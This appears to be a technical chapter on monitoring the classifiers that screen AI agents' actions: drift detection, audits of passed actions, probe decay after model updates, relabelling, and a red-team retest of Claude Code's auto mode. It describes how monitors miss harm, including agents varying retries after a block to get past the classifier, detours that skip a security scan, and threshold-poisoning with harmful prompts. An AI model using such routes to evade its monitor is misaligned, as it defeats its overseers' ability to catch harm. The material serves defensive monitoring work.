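An unsuitable threshold can do harm even if the classifier still ranks actions well. For example, the team of five reviewers can check 480 flags a day. If a new tool accounts for 50,000 of the day's million actions, and the classifier flags 1% of the tool's harmless actions at the old threshold, the tool alone would produce about 500 false alarms, more than the team can handle. If the scores of the new actions shifted downwards instead, there would be no extra flags, and harmful actions would get through unnoticed. The developer should therefore report the FNR and FPR at the threshold chosen in advance, along with the AUC. If the error rates are bad but the AUC is good, moving the threshold may be enough. If the AUC is poor, the classifier needs better training data or more information.

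## Detecting drift once the classifier is running

Held-out tests cover only the changes a developer anticipated. Once the classifier is running, the developer has to detect any others in a live stream of unlabeled actions. The developer can track what the actions look like, how the classifier scores them, how many it flags, and how often a second model disagrees with it. None of these is an error rate. Calculating the FNR and FPR requires labels, and people can label only a tiny share of a million actions a day.

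### What the unlabelled signals show

Inputs can change a lot without affecting the classifier's errors. Suppose a company moves its code to a new server, so every command contains an unfamiliar address. A detector that compares new commands with old ones will raise an alarm. But the rules on who may delete which branch haven't changed, and a classifier that ignores addresses will make the same mistakes as before.

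*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in decision models that answered questions about texts by choosing from a fixed list. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models and gave them streams of 400 texts, with the second half coming from an unfamiliar source. One detector measured how far each text lay from familiar ones in the model's internal representation. When the unfamiliar texts were requests that often fitted none of the options, this detector raised an alarm in 98% of the larger model's streams, although accuracy fell only from 91% to 86%. It raised an alarm equally often for a group of sources that included banking queries, and the model's accuracy on those queries was 56%.

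Errors can also rise when none of the usual signals change. Suppose the classifier in the running example matches the judge's error rates, so it misses 170 of the 1,000 harmful actions a day. A new company rule then makes 500 previously harmless deletions a day count as harmful, and the classifier keeps passing them. The commands, scores and flag rate stay the same, but the daily misses rise from 170 to 670 and the FNR from 17% to 45%.

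High confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each comment. They added random noise to the embeddings to imitate an update of the language model. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the classifier's errors had a confidence above 0.8.

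This is weak evidence about real updates. Sahoo and colleagues say the noise turns an embedding by about 1 degree, but their formula adds noise to each of roughly 900 numbers, which would turn it by about 30 degrees. They acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways. A developer would also probably notice a drop of 0.12 in average confidence, but couldn't tell from it how much accuracy the classifier had lost.

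When prevalence changes, the flag rate is a better signal of drift than the classifier's confidence or the texts themselves. Saeed and colleagues tested drift detectors on streams in which only the frequency of each category changed. Detectors based on confidence or on the texts detected the change in at most 1% of streams, because each text still resembled earlier ones. A test that compared the mix of predicted categories with the usual mix detected it in 95% to 99% of streams.

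For a runtime monitor, the mix of predicted categories is the flag rate. If harmful actions doubled to 2,000 a day in the running example, daily flags would rise from 4,826 to 5,652. That increase of 826 is far more than the chance variation of about 70, but a rise in the FPR from 0.40% to 0.48% would add about as many flags, and distinguishing the two requires labels.

A second model, used as a judge, gives verdicts that are closer to labels. The developer can run the judge on 10,000 random actions a day and count how often it disagrees with the classifier. The sample would contain about five of the newly harmful deletions, which the judge may flag if its instructions include the new rule on deletions. The judge will also flag about 40 harmless actions in the sample, so the developer should count disagreements separately for each kind of action. When the judge and the classifier both miss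 a harmful action, they don't disagree, so running the judge on more actions won't reveal the misses they share.

### Why reviewing only the flags hides misses

Reviewers label flagged actions as part of their normal work. These labels measure precision, but they don't include the harmful actions the classifier missed. If the FNR doubled from 17% to 34%, reviewers would find 660 harmful actions a day instead of 830, and precision would fall from 17% to 14%. They would see the same numbers if the FNR stayed at 17% and the agents took 795 harmful actions a day instead of 1,000. A team that looked only at flagged actions could therefore mistake a failing classifier for better-behaved agents.

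To find misses, people have to review actions the classifier passed. In the running example, 170 harmful actions are among the 995,174 passed ones. A random audit of 10,000 finds 1.7 of them on average and none 18% of the time. Even if the FNR doubled, the audit would find two or fewer misses about a third of the time. At five minutes per action, five reviewers would need 21 working days to complete the audit.

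A random 5% of passed actions, the share OpenAI sends for further review, would be about 50,000 actions a day here and would contain eight or nine misses. Checking them by hand would take more than 500 people, so a developer would need models to do most of the checking and would mainly find the misses those models recognise.

### Auditing the passed actions more efficiently

Stratified sampling, which the developer used earlier to measure the judge, also makes this audit more efficient. Actions that use high-impact tools again form one group. Actions that score just below the classifier's threshold form another, because they are more likely to be misses. The split of the 170 misses in this table is an assumption.

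| Passed actions | Number | Misses among them | Labelled by people | Misses found on average | Each stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 5,000 | 60 | 2,000 | 24 | 2.5 actions |
| Other actions with high-impact tools | 20,000 | 80 | 5,000 | 20 | 4 actions |
| Everything else | 970,174 | 30 | 3,000 | 0.09 | 323 actions |

The same 10,000 labels now find about 44 misses instead of 1.7. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but it varies widely between audits. About nine audits in ten find no misses in the last group and give an estimate of around 140. The tenth finds one, which adds 323 to the estimate. When that happens, the developer should label more actions from that group before concluding that the FNR has more than doubled.

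The audit is weakest in the last group, as was the sample used to measure the judge, and it can miss an inherited blind spot there. If a new kind of harm added 500 misses a day to that group, the audit would have about a one in five chance of finding none of them. It would find about 120 if the same misses involved high-impact tools.

### Turning a few human labels into an alarm

Audits produce a series of estimates, and the developer needs a rule for when these justify an alarm. Testing each day's estimate at the usual 5% level gives a 79% chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days without drift. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) solves this with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the developer can check them as often as they like. The method also works when labels arrive late.

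Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend this method to use unlabelled cases as well. A second model, the predictor, labels every case in a sample. Wherever its label differs from the classifier's verdict, the method counts a predicted error. People label a few further cases, which the predictor labels too. The estimated error rate is

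η × (average predicted error on the unlabelled cases) + average of (true error − η × predicted error) on the human-labelled cases

The number η controls how much the estimate relies on the predictor. Suppose η is 1 and the predictor flags 3% of 1,500 unlabelled verdicts as errors. On 100 verdicts that people also checked, the predictor flags 2% as errors and people flag 5%. The predictor's figure is therefore about 3 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 3% + (5% − 2%) = 6%.

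The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the predictor is, provided that both samples are random and η depends only on earlier data. The best η is

η = covariance of true and predicted error / [(1 + n/N) × variance of predicted error]

where *n* is the number of human-labelled cases in each step and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the previous 60 steps. If the predictor's errors have nothing to do with the real ones, the covariance is close to zero and the method falls back on the human labels.

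The method then averages the estimates over all steps since launch and puts a lower bound under that average. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the average error so far > upper bound on the error at launch + tolerance

If the average never exceeds the tolerated level, the bounds are wide enough to keep the chance of ever raising an alarm below a limit the developer chooses. In most of the experiments that limit was 25%, which would be high for a monitor whose alarms interrupt a team's work.

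#### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues monitored a trained image classifier, language models that answered questions, and a radio receiver. In the first two experiments, each step provided one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. None of the experiments involved agents' actions.

| | Average error passes the limit | Alarm with predictions and labels | Alarm with labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
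| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Harder questions for a language model | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

In the question-answering test, the older method needed 250 human labels after the error had passed the limit, and using the predictor saved about 30 of them. A better predictor saved more. The alarm came at step 509 with a small Qwen model and at about step 450 with GPT-4.1. With a poor predictor, the method took about as long to raise the alarm as it did with labels alone, and a version that kept η at 1 could take longer.

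Some methods use no human labels after launch, including *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which tries to detect a rise in errors rather than any change in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues object that these methods rely on calibration assumptions that are hard to check. The label-free method they tested for comparison assumes that any increase in correct verdicts wrongly suspected of being errors is no larger than the share of real errors it misses. That method raised no alarm during the image test.

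Averaging since launch delays every version of the alarm. The harder questions began at step 200, but the average didn't pass the limit until step 280. The delay is longer when the quiet period before the change is longer. If a classifier's error rate is 5% for 300 days and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another 75 days to rise by two points. Restarting the average every month would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

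#### When the predictor shares the classifier's errors

The judge is the obvious predictor, but it may share many of the classifier's errors. In the earlier joint-miss example, the judge missed 28 of the 40 harmful actions that the classifier missed. As the predictor, it would identify only the other 12 as classifier errors, and it would also mark 6 correct verdicts as errors. The correction still counts the 28 shared misses, but only through the cases that people label.

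The estimate is therefore right on average but hardly more precise than one from human labels alone. With plenty of unlabelled cases and the best η, combining the judge's predictions with 100 human labels would give an estimate as precise as one from about 116 human labels alone. If the judge had the same FNR but independent errors, that number would be about 149. A larger η also requires wider bounds, which could cancel this small gain.

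An even bigger problem is that harm is rare. Among the passed actions in the running example, people would find about one miss for every 5,900 actions they labeled, and the judge's predicted errors would include up to 4,000 harmless actions. Combining misses and false alarms into one error rate doesn't help, because 3,996 of the 4,166 daily errors are false alarms, and doubling the misses would barely change the total. The method should work better if the developer applies it separately to each group in the audit, since about one in 83 passed actions just below the threshold is a miss.

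### Abstaining on unfamiliar actions

While the developer waits for labels, the classifier can pass the cases it is likely to get wrong to a stronger model or a person. These cases are hard to identify. Saeed and colleagues compute a risk score for each decision from signals such as the gap between the two most likely answers and the number of possible answers. For the smaller model, the score also reflects whether its answer changes when the options are reordered. The model answers only if its risk score is below a threshold.

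They choose the threshold with *Learn-then-Test*. They use half of a labelled calibration set to fit the risk score and propose thresholds, which they order from strict to permissive. On the other half, they calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate among answered cases at each threshold in turn. They stop at the first threshold whose limit is above the target and use the one before it. If the limit is above the target even at the strictest threshold, the model answers nothing.

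With at least 90% probability, the error rate among answered cases stays below the target. This guarantee holds only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration set. Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data don't represent, so for those they report only how often the error rate exceeded the target.

The target error rate in the main comparison was 10%. Each model was tested 27 times, once for each combination of nine kinds of shifted text and three training runs. With the more elaborate score, the smaller model answered 33% of the shifted texts with an average error rate of 5.2%, and it exceeded the target in 4 tests. The larger model answered 60% with an error rate of 6.2% and exceeded the target in 6. When a threshold on the model's highest probability was used instead, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 tests and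 the larger in 5, so the more elaborate score clearly helped only the smaller one.

With a target error rate of 5%, the smaller model answered none of the shifted texts and the larger one answered 1.4%. The calibration sets were too small for such a strict target. Even a threshold with no errors needs 45 answered cases to bring the upper limit on the error rate below 5%, and most thresholds produced some errors.

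Unfamiliarity was a poor predictor of which decisions were wrong. A score based only on distance from familiar texts had an AUC of 0.54 for the smaller model's errors and 0.50 for the larger model's. Using that distance to choose each text's threshold also made little difference. In a later analysis, applying the stricter of two thresholds to every text reduced the failures to 3 and 2 of 27, but Saeed and colleagues want this confirmed on other data.

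They also tried switching to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm. On a set of exam questions that the smaller model often got wrong with high confidence, this cut the share of streams that exceeded the target from 98% to 44% for that model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the requests that often fitted none of the options, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model. That model answered fewer texts but got a larger share of them wrong.

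A runtime monitor would need a different target, because a monitor that passed every action in the running example would already meet a limit of 10%. The developer would have to limit the share of passed actions that are harmful, which is currently 0.017%. To certify that this share is below 0.05%, the developer would need a sample of about 4,600 labelled passed actions with no harmful action among them. At the current rate, a random sample of that size would contain at least one harmful action more than half the time.

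### How blocking changes the stream

A runtime monitor also causes some of the drift it has to detect, because a blocked agent usually tries something else. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent is instructed to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The process also ends after repeated blocks if there is no user to ask.

Repeated attempts inflate the number of flags. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), which screens agents' tool calls with formally verified rules rather than a trained classifier, a small Qwen agent made 271 blocked calls while attempting only 141 distinct actions. When agents were told the reason for each block, blocked calls across all models fell from 983 to 719. Agents then met the missing requirement, for example by asking for confirmation, for 9.1% of blocked actions, up from 5.5%. A developer who added such explanations to a monitor could therefore see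 the flag rate fall by about a quarter with no change in the classifier's accuracy.

An agent that varies its attempts also has more chances to get one past the classifier. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three gets through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³ ≈ 0.43). Auto mode's limit of three blocks in a row allows three attempts. Repeating an identical command would probably get the same verdict, so the real figure depends on how much the agent changes its approach.

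The alternative route can also lack a protection that the original had. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that must scan a file and verify an existing authorisation before uploading it. If the scanning service is unavailable, the agent may use another scanner, or it may skip the scan and call an upload tool directly. The paper is about failed steps, but an agent faces the same choice when a step is blocked. The upload may look harmless to a classifier that doesn't know the scan is missing.

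The developer should therefore record which actions follow a block and audit them as a separate group. Counting the distinct aims the agent achieved despite a block also helps, because the false negative rate per action can stay at 17% while the agent achieves a growing number of harmful aims.

### A monitoring schedule

In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2023) want developers to be able to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, because each alarm takes someone's time. Detectors tuned on short tests are usually too sensitive to stay within such a rate. Saeed and colleagues aimed for false alarms in at most 5% of their streams, but their test of predicted categories produced them in 6% to 10%. With a million actions a day, even a 5% chance of a false alarm in every 400 actions would mean 125 false alarms a day.

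For every action, the developer should log the classifier's exact input, the score, the threshold and the verdict, along with the tool, customer and session. The log should also record the versions of the agent, classifier and policy, and whether the action followed a block. For audited actions, it should include the probability with which the developer selected them, because the sampling weights depend on it.

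| What to check | When | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, scores and flag rate for each tool and customer | Daily | A change larger than the normal variation over past weeks | Label actions from the group that changed |
| The judge's verdicts on 10,000 random actions, under the current rules | Daily | More disagreements than usual on one kind of action | Have people label the disagreements |
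| Human labels on flagged actions | Daily | Precision falls | Use the audit to tell whether false alarms or misses have increased |
| Human labels on about 480 passed actions, chosen as in the audit table | Every working day | The lower bound on a group's miss rate exceeds its limit | Send all such actions to a stronger model and look for the cause |
| Actions that follow a block | Daily sample | The agent reaches a forbidden aim by another route | Stop the session and block that route as well |
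| Incident reports and user complaints | On arrival | One confirmed serious miss | Require human approval for that kind of action until the cause is clear |

The first two checks can show that something has changed, but they don't justify retraining on their own. If the alarm concerns a new database tool, for example, one reviewer can label 300 of the tool's actions that the classifier passed in about three days. If none is harmful, the true share of harmful actions among those passed is probably below 1%, which may be acceptable for a tool that only reads data but not for one that can delete it. If several are harmful, the developer has evidence of a failure and some of the labels needed to correct it.

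## Updating the classifier when the agent, the judge or the policy changes

When a drift alarm reflects real errors, the right repair depends on what changed. The developer often knows about the change in advance, because the company plans to replace the agent's model, switch to another judge or rewrite its rules.

| Change | What goes out of date | What stays valid | Main repair |
|---|---|---|---|
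| New agent model | A probe's weights and threshold, and the mix of actions in the training data | Labels of old actions | Reset the threshold, retrain, and add the new agent's actions |
| New judge | The judge's labels and its measured error rates | The recorded actions and the human labels | Relabel the training data |
| New policy | Every label, human or not, on actions that the new rule covers | Labels on all other actions | Have people relabel the reference set, then have the judge relabel the training data |

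A company that uses the newest model as both agent and judge changes both each time it upgrades. It should change them one at a time if it can, because otherwise it can't tell which change caused a rise in errors.

### Why a new agent model can break a probe

A classifier that reads text gives a command the same score whichever model wrote it, although a new agent may issue different commands. A probe reads the activations of the agent's own model, and these change whenever the model's weights change, even if the text is identical.

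A linear probe's score depends on w · x + b. If an update moves an action's activations from x to x + d, this sum changes by w · d. When d is the same for every action, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the old threshold no longer gives the same error rates. For example, if the scores of harmless actions follow a bell curve and the threshold gives an FPR of 1%, an upward shift of one standard deviation raises the FPR to about 9%. The same shift downwards lowers it to 0.04% and lets more harmful actions through. When d differs between actions, the ranking can change too, and the AUC may fall.

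In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how much the AUC of linear probes falls when the model is updated but the probes are left unchanged. Duan trained the probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes screened prompts rather than actions, looking for harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among similarly worded harmless ones.

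Some updates used *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. Each test in this table combines one probe, layer, training run and update. The LoRA row counts each set of added weights twice, once kept separate and once merged into the model, though merging made almost no difference.

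| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 1,440 | −0.04 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.06 | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, the AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of the tests for personal data but in 8% of those for unsafe requests with harmless lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal data, which may have changed the activations that the personal-data probes used. Recall at a strict threshold could also drop substantially when AUC changed little. For probes of harmful requests, the median AUC fell by 0.024, while the median recall at an FPR of 1% fell by 10 percentage points.

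Duan then tried to predict which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used the kind of update, the probe's task, layer and original AUC, and measurements of the probe's weights and the original activations. It needed no labels from the updated model, although it was trained on labelled tests of other updates. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual changes in AUC, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for a table of average past changes. The gain was smallest when the model was unfamiliar to the predictor. A developer with dozens of probes could use such a predictor to decide which to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

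The updates mostly preserved the information that the probes needed. In 42 cases, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Another repair, *realignment*, needed no labels. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, fitted a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones, and gave the mapped activations to the old probe. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and realignment was enough in all 111. For personal data, it restored the AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. To use realignment, a developer has to save activations from the old model before retiring it.

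### Resetting the threshold

Even when a probe's AUC is restored or unchanged after a model update, its old threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate (FPR). Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes' thresholds to an FPR of 1% on harmless prompts and kept them fixed through 16 public model updates. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and at least halved in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006, so none of the probes counted as stale by Duan's criteria.

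In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1% to 15%. In the running example, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 a day to 151,000, which a team would easily notice. A fall in recall is harder to notice. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the probe's recall fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. A team watching the flag rate would have seen fewer flags and might have concluded that things were going well.

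Eight of the ten increases came from updates to base models, most of which turned them into chat models. A company that already runs agents is less likely to make that change. In the other nine tests, which mostly covered updates from one chat model to another, the FPR doubled in two and halved in one. The two groups of tests also used different prompt formats, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

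To correct the FPR, the developer runs 1,000 saved harmless prompts through the updated model and moves the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of them. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average FPR within 2% of its target without any new labels. Recall then depends on how well the old probe works on the new model. After the worst update, it was 35%, compared with 40% before. Realignment was less reliable for correcting the FPR. With one way of fitting the mapping, the FPR was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, and with another in 13 of 27.

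An operator who can tolerate only a much lower FPR needs more stored examples. At an FPR of 0.05%, which five reviewers could handle, 1,000 harmless actions would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms, so the developer would need tens of thousands of harmless actions.

### How long a probe can be reused

It is unclear how often an update damages a probe's AUC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to chat and reasoning models built from them. The direction that separated safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the AUC changed by no more than about 0.05 and often rose. However, in a separate test set, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, at a threshold that Tsatsos hadn't tuned to a particular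 FPR.

Part of the disagreement with Duan may come from the choice of prompts. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and harmless ones that use the same alarming words, and Duan's most stable probes also used XSTest. But prompt choice can't be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim cite another study that used XSTest and found that AUC fell by 5 to 10 points on average after LoRA fine-tuning.

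*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) proposes a probe that depends less on one model's activations. The developer chooses several hundred fixed examples, called *anchors*, and runs them through the model. The probe then receives the angles between a new example's activations and those of each anchor. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles stay the same. These probes lost less performance than ordinary ones after LoRA and QLoRA updates.

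Anchors also let developers move a probe to a model with a different number of activations. An ordinary probe can't be moved this way because its list of weights would have the wrong length. On average, the moved probes' margin over chance in AUC was at least 85% of the margin for probes trained on the new model. But some transfers failed completely. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem had an AUC of 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79. Developers can't tell in advance which transfers will fail, so they still need to test a moved probe on labelled actions from the new agent.

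A developer who has kept labelled transcripts can also retrain the probe by feeding them through the new model and recording its activations. The old labels still apply, because whether a deletion was authorised doesn't depend on which model reads the transcript. The new model's activations may differ when it acts on its own, so the training data should also include some of its own actions.

### Text classifiers and judges also age

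A text classifier doesn't depend on one model's activations, but it can still do worse on a new model's output. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using models trained to choose the better of two answers. These models didn't screen actions, but they closely resemble both fine-tuned judges and classifiers that read text.

Singh and colleagues collected answers to maths problems and multiple-choice questions with known solutions. One set came from older, weaker models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2-7B, and the other from newer, stronger ones such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B. They paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognising a model's style. They then fine-tuned three models as judges on either the older or the newer answers, using explanations written by GPT-4o. A judge got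 credit for a pair only if it chose the right answer in both presentation orders.

Every judge trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, but this may be because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. Better evidence that the training data had aged comes from comparing judges on the same new answers, where those trained on newer answers always did better than those trained on older ones. On the maths problems, the largest gain was 7.6 percentage points, for a 24-billion-parameter judge trained on pairs of good and bad verdicts. Judges that only imitated good verdicts gained little.

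The retrained judges did almost as well on older answers as before, and some did better. A company that runs old and new agents side by side may therefore be able to use one updated classifier for both.

Retraining from scratch may not be necessary. Singh and colleagues also continued training the judges built on older maths answers, using newer answers for about 1,000 steps, roughly a third as long as the original training. For two of the three models, this worked almost as well on newer answers as training from scratch. On older answers, two of the three did better than judges trained only on newer ones, and the other did worse.

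Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions that hadn't appeared in their training than on new answers to familiar questions, and the largest model lost the most accuracy on the maths problems. A monitor will therefore probably handle a new agent doing familiar tasks better than a new agent doing new kinds of work. The test set should include both cases, and the developer should report the results for each separately.

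### Relabelling after a change of judge

If the developer switches to a better judge but keeps the old labels, the classifier learns from a mixture of the two. Take the type B actions from the test for inherited errors, which the old judge flagged 35% of the time. Suppose the new judge flags them 80% of the time but has labelled only 30% of the training data. The share of type B actions with a "harmful" label is then

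0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.485

An ideal classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would still miss all of them. If the new judge relabelled everything, the score would rise to 0.80 and the classifier would catch them all.

Before paying for that, the developer should run both judges on the reference set and on a sample of recorded actions, and have people read the cases where they disagree. Suppose that, in a day's million actions, the new judge catches half of the 170 harmful ones the old judge missed but misses 2% of the 830 the old judge caught, and that each judge raises 3,996 false alarms, half of which they share. About one in 25 of the actions flagged only by the new judge would then be harmful, compared with about one in 120 of those flagged only by the old judge. The new judge's new misses are therefore much harder to find by reading disagreements in the recorded sample, so the developer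 should look for them mainly among the harmful actions in the reference set.

The two judges may also disagree because they interpret the policy differently. If they disagree about whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push, the developer should state the answer in the policy before either judge labels more data.

### Relabelling after a change of policy

A policy change makes some human labels wrong too. When a company starts requiring the owner's approval for branch deletions, as in the earlier example, people should first relabel the branch deletions in the reference set. The developer then gives the judge the new rule and measures its error rates on those deletions. If the error rates are acceptable, the developer has the judge relabel the branch deletions in the training data. Labels on database commands and uploads can stay as they are.

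This only works if the logs record whether the owner had approved. If they don't, nobody can relabel the old deletions, and the developer has to collect new ones. In the meantime, ordinary software could block every branch deletion that has no recorded approval.

The developer should keep the old labels and the dates when they applied. Otherwise, a later comparison might count the old classifier's verdicts as mistakes even though they were right at the time.

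### Comparing the old classifier with the new one

After retraining, the developer runs the old and new classifiers on the same frozen reference set, which nobody trains on or adds to during the comparison. Actions from a new agent or tool go into a separate set with its own results. Both classifiers' thresholds should produce the same number of flags on ordinary traffic, since the new classifier could otherwise appear better just because it flags more.

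Suppose the reference set contains 200 harmful actions. The old classifier misses 40 of them and the new one 30:

| | New classifier catches | New classifier misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier catches | 156 | 4 | 160 |
| Old classifier misses | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The update catches 14 actions that the old classifier missed and misses 4 that it caught. If neither classifier were better, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3% of the time. The net gain would still be 10 if the new classifier caught 25 more actions and missed 15 that the old one caught, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The developer would also have 15 new misses to explain instead of 4.

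Someone should read every new miss. Four unrelated misses may be acceptable if the update also makes 14 new catches. If all four involve the same database tool, the update has probably made the classifier worse at screening actions that use that tool, and the developer should add similar examples to the training data and retrain before release.

The next step is a trial on live actions. The old classifier keeps blocking actions, while the new one only records its verdicts. People label a sample of the actions on which the two disagree, including some from every tool and customer. Because the new classifier doesn't block anything yet, the trial can't show how agents react to its blocks. To find out, the developer can let the new classifier block actions in a small share of sessions, with the old classifier and its threshold ready to be restored.

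Repeated use gradually makes a reference set less reliable. If the developer tests twenty versions on it and releases the best, that version's score is partly due to luck. A final check needs actions that weren't used to choose the version, preferably ones held by an outside group.

### Apollo Research's retest of auto mode

Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, run such a check on Claude Code's auto mode. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data leaks, safety-related threats and a broad range of other failures. Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) calls the work a pilot and also lists tests on existing benchmarks.

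Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then gave the classifier the extra repository facts described earlier and added rules on handling data. The classifier is a prompted model, so no training labels changed. Apollo retested it on attacks Anthropic had never had access to.

On these held-out attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across the shared and held-out attacks combined fell from 12% to 7%.

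The two percentages on the held-out set have very different bases. If the old version had also missed 12% of the held-out attacks, then out of 1,000 attacks it missed 120 and caught 880. The new version catches 60 of the 120 but loses about 18 of the 880, which leaves 78 misses. The total falls by 42, and almost a quarter of the remaining misses are new. With *m* for the old miss rate, the new one is

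0.5m + 0.02(1 − m)

The new miss rate is lower than the old rate, *m*, only if *m* is above about 3.8%. For a kind of attack that the old version missed 1% of the time, the same rates would raise misses to about 2.5%. A developer should count gains and losses separately for each kind of action, since an update that helps overall can make the classifier worse on kinds it already handled well.

The held-out set makes this better evidence than a retest on the attacks Anthropic had studied. But Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks there were or how the change affected the FPR, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions overall, including harmless ones. Chance may also explain some of the catches lost after the update, because a prompted model can give different verdicts on different runs. Running the old version twice would have shown how many verdicts change without any update.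 Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were designed to get past the classifier. Neither company is a disinterested source, since Anthropic was reporting on its own product and Apollo is developing Watcher, a monitor for coding agents, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*.

### Why the classifier shouldn't learn from its own verdicts

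A running monitor produces a million verdicts a day, and training on them can make a classifier's weakness permanent. For example, the ideal classifier trained on the old judge's labels scored type B actions at 0.35 and passed them all. If the developer labels those actions "harmless" and retrains, the next classifier will score them like any other harmless action. A lower threshold might have caught them before the retraining, but afterwards no threshold can separate them from harmless actions.

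Human review of the flags doesn't prevent this, because reviewers can only change a label from "harmful" to "harmless", and their mistakes can remove correct "harmful" labels. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of some kind of harmful action and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see. Only 48% of these actions end up labelled "harmful", so an ideal classifier trained on these labels passes all of them at a threshold of 0.5.

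Martin and Roger's model improved by training on its own verdicts, but it produced new reasoning about each transcript before every round of training. Training on a monitor's stored verdicts does not include this step.

Harmful actions stored as harmless can also distort the threshold. Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 harmless prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest, then used the set to reset its threshold. The probe was allowed to flag 1% of the set, and those ten prompts used up that allowance. The new threshold therefore lay above the score of every harmless prompt, and the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. They chose the ten to do as much damage as possible, so ordinary misses would do less. But an operator who resets the threshold on actions that the monitor passed should first have people check the highest-scoring ones.

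To avoid these problems, the developer should record where each label came from and treat actions the monitor passed as unlabeled. The judge can label a sample of these actions after seeing what happened next, and people can check some of its labels. The developer should keep human-confirmed misses in the training data through every later update, and hold back other examples of the same kind to test whether each new version still catches them.
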